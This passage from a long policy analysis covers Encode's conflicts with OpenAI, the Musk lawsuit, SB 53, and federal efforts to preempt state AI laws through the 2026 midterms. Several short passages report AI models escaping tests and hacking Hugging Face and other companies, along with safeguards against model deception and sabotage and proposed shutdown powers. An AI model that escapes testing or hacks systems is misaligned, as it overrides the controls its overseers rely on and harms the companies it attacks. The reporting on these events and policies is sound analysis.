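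Kwon replied that Musk was trying to damage OpenAI for his own financial benefit, and that Encode had been one of the first outsiders to file in his support. He said it was odd for a safety organisation to side with Musk, and that OpenAI could fairly ask whether a competitor was working with Encode because Encode had not fully disclosed its funding. He called the subpoenas a routine step that did not imply wrongdoing by anyone. He said lawyers ask for "all" documents as an opening position and then negotiate, and he thought most of the wording showed that OpenAI's concern was Musk. He also said that the process server had phoned Calvin beforehand, and that OpenAI had never opposed SB 53 and had only commented on how to fit it with other standards.

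Some of Kwon's defence holds up. OpenAI had filed counterclaims accusing Musk of harassment. Michael Page, a former litigator and OpenAI employee quoted by thezvi, accepted that this gave the company a right to relevant information from outsiders if its requests were narrow and well founded. Page had worked on the Not for Private Gain letter, so he wasn't neutral, but his objections are specific. He pointed out that filing an amicus brief doesn't make a group a party to the case, and that nonprofits file such briefs all the time and subpoenaing them for it is highly unusual. Encode had also stated in the brief that only Encode and its lawyers had paid for it.

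Page's list of the other targets weakens both sides' explanations. OpenAI had also subpoenaed the watchdog group the Midas Project, the campaign group Eko, and Whitmer's new organisation, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. None had filed a brief in Musk's case, but all had campaigned against the restructuring. The subpoena to Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, didn't mention SB 53. Calvin was right that the demand about the bill had little to do with Musk, but OpenAI probably chose its targets for opposing the restructuring rather than for supporting SB 53.

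It's harder to tell whether OpenAI's leaders meant to frighten anyone. Timothy Lee, a journalist who had covered such cases for 20 years, had never heard of a company behaving this way, but he found it plausible that OpenAI had hired aggressive lawyers and not watched them closely. Kwon defended the requests rather than offering that excuse.

Johnston said that if OpenAI had asked whether Musk funded him, he would have answered "man I wish". Instead it had in effect demanded a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had talked to about the restructuring, weeks before the attorneys general were due to decide on it. Helen Toner, who left OpenAI's board after the failed attempt to remove Altman, praised some of the company's safety work but condemned "the dishonesty & intimidation tactics" in its policy work. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment,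 said he was possibly risking his whole career by writing that "this doesn't seem great". He agreed that Musk was out to get the company, but thought it could fight him on what was already public without becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

### Encode's funders

Kwon was right that Encode hadn't fully disclosed its funding. On its website, Encode names seven institutional funders as examples, including the Heising-Simons Foundation, the Archewell Foundation, the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. It gives no amounts and doesn't name its individual donors. The list also omits the Omidyar Network, which was funding Encode in the spring of 2025. Encode says on the site that it takes no money from corporations, foreign governments or executives at top AI companies.

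Two of the names have links to OpenAI's competitors that a lawyer could find suspicious, but the links are remote, and nothing public shows that a competitor directed Encode's work. Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, which may be why OpenAI named the institute in the subpoena. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main donor, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic, one of OpenAI's chief competitors, and Encode's ban covers AI companies' executives but not their investors. Many people in AI safety opposed the restructuring, so Encode didn't need a hidden backer to oppose it. Encode's incomplete disclosure justified asking about Musk's money, but not demanding its correspondence about a state bill.

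### How the restructuring and the lawsuit ended

OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, after Delaware's attorney general finished her review. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the new company's board and received about 26% of its shares. The company's directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders on safety and security questions. That is part of what Calvin and his co-signers had requested in May, although the profit cap is gone. Encode says it improved the outcome, and the overlap with the May letter makes this plausible. But Musk, the two attorneys general and other nonprofits were also pressing OpenAI, and nobody can separate Encode's influence from theirs.

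Musk's case went to trial in the spring of 2026. He wanted to remove Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dismantle the for-profit company, and have up to $150 billion paid to the foundation, Ruwitch (2026) reported. On 18 May an advisory jury found that he had sued too late. The judge adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and promised to appeal, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit structure, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The trial therefore didn't settle the issue that had brought Encode into the case.

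### Critic and negotiating partner

After Calvin's thread, Revanur published a much milder statement on X. She wrote that OpenAI's worry about collusion was reasonable, and that the company "wants to be a force for good" and is "criticized disproportionately". In the 80,000 Hours interview, Qureshi told her that the statement read like appeasement from a group that OpenAI had intimidated, and seemed to excuse the company.

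Revanur answered that she had mainly wanted the public to know about the incident, and that her statement had also said OpenAI's conduct fell well below the standards it should hold itself to. But she didn't want to rule out working with the company, because Encode would meet its lobbyists again in every state where Encode backed a bill. She thinks OpenAI's later support for the Illinois audit law vindicated her. But she attributes that support mainly to pressure on the company, and Calvin's thread probably contributed more to that than her statement did. Her stronger point is that companies may listen more readily to groups they see as good-faith critics.

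Calvin criticised OpenAI again despite the milder tone. In February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it rated a "high" cybersecurity risk under its own safety framework. SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow that framework. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards that the framework requires at that risk level, which are meant to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research.

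OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the extra safeguards apply only when a model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, although it admitted it has no definitive way to measure this. Calvin read the documents and wrote that the criteria didn't look ambiguous to him. He thought OpenAI should have admitted that it hadn't followed its plan, or changed the plan before the release. OpenAI published its clarification in the safety report that came out with the model, which supports his complaint about timing even if the company's reading is correct. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

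Revanur said in the 2026 interview that relations with OpenAI had "improved quite a bit", and the company has since moved closer to Encode's positions. In August it asked California to strengthen SB 53 after its own models had escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September it asked Congress for mandatory national rules, with independent assessment and evaluations before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). But its president was also helping to fund a super PAC (a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections) that wants federal law to override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*). Revanur had already accused OpenAI of associating itself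 with the super PAC or keeping its distance, depending on which suited it.

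## Adam Billen and Sunny Gandhi in Congress, and the defence of state AI laws

Adam Billen and Sunny Gandhi, Encode's co-executive directors, have spent much of their time in Washington resisting the super PAC's demand for a federal law that overrides state AI laws. Billen ran a winning school board campaign in Seattle, did public opinion research at the consultancy FGS Global, and published quantitative studies of American political psychology. Gandhi's background is more technical. He held jobs at NASA and elsewhere, and worked on a test of how well AI models reason about law, which he presented at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

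Billen's and Gandhi's jobs at Encode overlap heavily. Billen's job, according to Encode, is to set policy priorities and build coalitions across parties and issues. Gandhi has led campaigns, including the co-sponsorship of SB 1047 and much of the effort against OpenAI's restructuring. Encode credits both men with nearly the same federal results: a provision on AI in nuclear weapons systems, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and the defeat of attempts to override state laws. Only Gandhi's biography says he "spearheaded" the nuclear provision, and only Billen's mentions work on AI companions. Both also campaigned for Congress to authorise and fund the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Gandhi has taken part in events or publications of the Federalist Society, a conservative legal network and a useful connection for a group that needs Republican votes.

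### Three federal measures

Congress passes a defence authorisation act every year to set military policy. The act for fiscal 2025, which became law in December 2024, states that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that a human must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Encode calls this the first American law to set guardrails for AI in nuclear weapons systems.

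The provision is a statement of policy with no penalty, so "restrictions", the word in Billen's biography, is a little strong. The Pentagon had already committed in 2022 to keeping a human in the loop for such decisions, and members of Congress had proposed a stricter ban in 2023, so the provision changed little at the time. But it made the commitment harder to abandon, because a president can rewrite a Pentagon document alone but needs Congress to repeal a statute. Encode later used the same method, putting existing commitments into law, on AI companies.

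The TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed in May 2025, has more force. The act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-generated. Websites and apps that host users' posts must also remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, enforces the removal rule. The House passed the act 409 to 2, and the Senate passed it without a recorded objection. With that much support, and Melania Trump's public backing, the act would probably have passed without Encode.

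Free-speech groups objected mainly to the removal rule and had little objection to punishing people who post such images. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy & Technology, which campaign for rights online, warned that a platform with 48 hours to decide will delete material before checking it. The act gives platforms legal protection when they remove lawful material in good faith, and it has no specific penalty for false requests. Someone could therefore use it to suppress journalism, satire or legal pornography. The critics also feared that services might weaken encryption to search private messages. President Trump gave them further reason to worry when he told Congress he would use the law for himself.

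These are serious objections, and a better act would have penalised bad-faith requests. But a victim can suffer lasting harm within hours, and before the act many had no quick way to make a platform respond. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that Encode values free speech and child safety equally, but she gave no example of a bill that Encode had changed or refused after Calvin's free-speech check. Encode campaigned for the TAKE IT DOWN Act with the removal rule included, whatever Calvin thought of it.

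The third measure was a complaint to the FTC. In January 2025 Encode, the Young People's Alliance and the Tech Justice Law Project asked the agency to investigate Replika, an app that offers users an AI friend or romantic partner. They alleged that its maker, Luka, advertised deceptively to vulnerable people, overstated the evidence that the app improves mental health, and designed the chatbot to make users emotionally dependent on it. The FTC doesn't have to act on such complaints. That September it opened an inquiry into companion chatbots and sent orders to seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, but not to Luka. Encode had identified the problem early, but no public evidence links its complaint to the inquiry.

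### From the moratorium to the executive order

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The moratorium would have blocked both SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which Encode was then trying to get passed.

In June, 260 state lawmakers, including at least one from every state, signed a letter against the ban. A Republican from South Carolina and a Democrat from South Dakota led it. Billen welcomed the letter in a statement for Encode, saying the ban would "leave millions of Americans vulnerable to harms that are already happening". His examples were deepfake pornography and scams aimed at old people. Focusing on such harms was sensible politics, since few senators would have defended AI scams. He didn't mention catastrophic risk, although the ban would also have stopped the state laws meant to address it.

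The ban's supporters in the Senate tried to save it by cutting it to five years and adding exemptions. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians against voice cloning, agreed to this compromise, then abandoned it. Her reversal fits Revanur's belief in letting Nashville singers speak for themselves. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The margin exaggerates the strength of the opposition, because even Ted Cruz, the ban's chief advocate in the Senate, voted to remove it once it was certain to lose. Seventeen Republican governors had opposed the ban, and they probably mattered more to Republican senators than any advocacy group did.

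The idea of preemption came back within months. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) recounts that in November President Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard". Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the next defence bill. Encode was one of more than 200 signatories of *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025), a letter published by the campaign group Demand Progress. Congress left preemption out of the bill.

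Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that told the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. The order also cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. Alan Butler, who directs the privacy group EPIC, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In July 2026 the FTC proposed a statement that federal rules can implicitly override a state law such as Colorado's AI Act. EPIC answered that the FTC lacks that power too.

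No court has settled the question, but pressure can lead a state to weaken its law without a ruling. Colorado replaced its 2024 act with a weaker law in May 2026, while Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original. Broadband Breakfast reports that EPIC complained the new version removes many important safety and testing requirements.

### The argument for one national standard

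The best case for preemption rests on the effects of differing state laws, not on a president's powers. Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), a January letter to Congress from a coalition of free-market and industry groups, argues that AI systems operate across state borders, while states have introduced hundreds of bills with different definitions and duties. A large company can pay lawyers to follow them all, but a startup can't, so the rules may protect the companies they are meant to restrain. The letter also argues that a few big states, where most Americans can't vote, could end up setting national policy. It asks only for a temporary override while Congress writes a national framework, with existing general laws still in force.

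Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank and one of the signatories' employers, had made a similar case in testimony to a House subcommittee. He urged Congress to act promptly and stop what he called the "Europeanization" of American technology policy.

Encode first answers that Congress has repeatedly failed to write the protections that would replace the state laws. If Congress overrides those laws first, people lose their existing protections in return for a promise of federal ones. Billen used this argument against the moratorium, and it applies equally to a temporary override, since companies already free of state rules would have less reason to help pass federal ones.

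The startup argument is also weak against the laws Encode cares most about, because their main duties fall on large developers. In a letter opposing preemption, Representative Doris Matsui (2025) pointed out that Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 and that OpenAI and Meta had both commented favourably on it. Laws on hiring, lending or health care could more plausibly burden startups, because they can apply to a business of any size.

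The complaint that a few states make policy for everyone is harder to answer, because Encode wants them to do so as leverage for a stronger federal law. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that such a law should also properly fund the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute. Texas voters can fairly object to rules that Californians chose, but those rules last only until Congress, where Texans are represented, agrees on a national law to replace them.

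### Billen's coalition and the 2026 drafts

Billen runs monthly calls with hundreds of allies. Revanur credits these calls, and other groups such as Americans for Responsible Innovation, with introducing people who would not otherwise have met. Opposition to preemption unites these allies even where their other aims differ, and by the spring of 2026 they were fighting the third attempt to preempt state AI laws. Revanur contrasted their unity with the other side, where the White House, companies and trade associations were still arguing over how much to concede.

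The alliance had become broad by the time of the November 2025 letter, whose signatories included Greenpeace, Actors' Equity, teachers' unions, school superintendents and groups of bereaved parents. The Center for Democracy & Technology also signed, despite its objections to the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Conservatives opposed preemption too, but few of their organisations signed this letter.

The letter also shows why people worry that such coalitions dilute their purpose. Its signatories wrote about jobs, housing, policing, children's chatbots and deepfakes, and mentioned biological weapons and cyberattacks on infrastructure only once, at the end of a long sentence. Someone who read only the letter would not guess that Encode, one of the signatories, was best known for laws on catastrophic risk. This does Encode little harm while the coalition is only blocking a bill, but more when Congress offers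 a trade.

Congress began to do that in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft combined rules for frontier developers with a three-year override of certain state laws, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. It drew opposition from industry, labour and civil society, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

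Critics disagreed about what Congress should do with the bill. The groups that signed Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* called the override the heart of the bill and the rest "wrapping", and wanted Congress to pass the useful parts separately. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed. He thought its sweeping override made it harmful overall, but argued for fixing it. Revanur's conditions put Encode closer to Bullock, since she would accept a strong enough federal law. Some of her allies would lose more from such a deal than she would.

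Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act showed how Congress could exploit this difference. The original bill would have barred states from placing new obligations on developers only in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. It spared state laws that protect minors, govern the businesses and people who use AI, or apply to everyone. Parents' groups and many unions could have kept most of what they wanted, while Encode would have lost the ability to build on SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Revanur had said in the spring that no proposal had satisfied any key part of the coalition or persuaded anyone to leave it, but this bill had a better chance of doing so than the moratorium ever did.

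### Leading the Future and the midterms

While Congress argued, the industry tried to influence who was elected to it. Fortune (2025) reported that the super PAC Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with plans to spend $100 million supporting friendly candidates from both parties and opposing those it thought were holding AI back. Its main backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. The often-quoted figure of $125 million is the total that the super PAC and its affiliated committees and nonprofits raised in the second half of 2025, according to the Washington news site NOTUS. They had $70 million of it at the start of 2026.

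In May 2026 Revanur told 80,000 Hours that super PACs like Leading the Future looked more and more like a "paper tiger" and that Encode was "not too threatened". She argued that money decides elections when it amplifies what voters already want, or when nobody is paying attention. She thought the second condition explained the 2024 success of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, whose former advisers helped create Leading the Future. But she thought AI was becoming too prominent and too unpopular for the same tactics to work.

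There was already evidence against her view. In March, Republican candidates won primaries in two Texas districts and one in North Carolina after Leading the Future spent $500,000 to $750,000 supporting each of them, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). A month after the interview, Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, lost the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in the House, the contest that both sides cared about most. Leading the Future had spent more than $8 million against him.

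The result wasn't a clear win for the industry, though. Fortune (2026) reported that groups favouring AI safety rules, including the Anthropic-backed network Public First, spent $19 million supporting Bores, more than twice as much as his opponents spent. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and promised not to follow either camp. Leading the Future kept one author of a state AI law out of Congress but didn't get an ally in his place. The race is at least as strong evidence against the idea that spending by safety groups can secure a seat.

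After that primary the industry grew cautious. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found shortly before the election that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The results in November were poor where Leading the Future did take risks:

| Race | Leading the Future's spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Over $8.1 million against Alex Bores | Bores lost to Micah Lasher |
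| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in the primary | Won the primary, lost in November |

The South Carolina and New York sums come from Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, and the North Carolina sum comes from White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. White puts the South Carolina spending lower, at nearly $4.1 million. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million left. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

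Revanur was largely right about the outcome, but her explanation needs amending. Cryptocurrency still influenced few voters, but *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake also lost three of the four competitive general election races it entered. Most of the beaten candidates in both industries' biggest races were Republicans, in a year when Democrats won Congress. Public First also spent money on Republicans who lost. Voters' dislike of AI probably hurt some candidates, but a bad year for Republicans explains much of the pattern.

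She had also predicted that AI wouldn't yet decide votes in these midterms, which looks too cautious. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, concluded that opposition to data centres helped shape key races, and voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. They were angry about the buildings rather than the loss of control that worries Encode, so their anger doesn't necessarily help laws on frontier models.

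A super PAC can also gain influence without winning close races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, where the winners will take office knowing who supported them. Any influence from that spending will show up in votes on preemption rather than in election results.

### After the election

The first signs favour Encode. On 19 November Trahan published a revised FRONTIER Act that would set a federal floor, overriding weaker state laws but letting states keep or pass stronger ones. By early December there were three serious federal bills on frontier AI, and none would override stronger state laws. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) called this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam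 Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require approval before any advanced model is released, and the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies.

Encode's coalition had contributed by making preemption politically risky to propose, but much else had changed too. AI agents had broken out of tests and hacked other companies, and people increasingly feared that AI would soon improve itself without human help. Even the White House, which had spent a year attacking state rules, now gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

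None of the three bills is law. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, and Obernolte hasn't formally joined the new version of the bill he once led. Jung, of the free-market group TechFreedom, warned in June that preemption would need a bipartisan compromise. A federal floor would need one too while Trump can veto it.

The states may move first again. On 18 November a report commissioned by Newsom proposed giving California the power to cap AI systems' ability to improve themselves and to order emergency shutdowns. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that the state's governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to work on the proposals with the legislature from January. Under a federal floor, such a law would survive if it counted as more protective than the national one, which is not always obvious. For example, a state might require an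 annual audit of a company's whole safety programme while the federal government required a narrower test before each release. Developers could then challenge the state law, and the dispute over preemption would continue in court.
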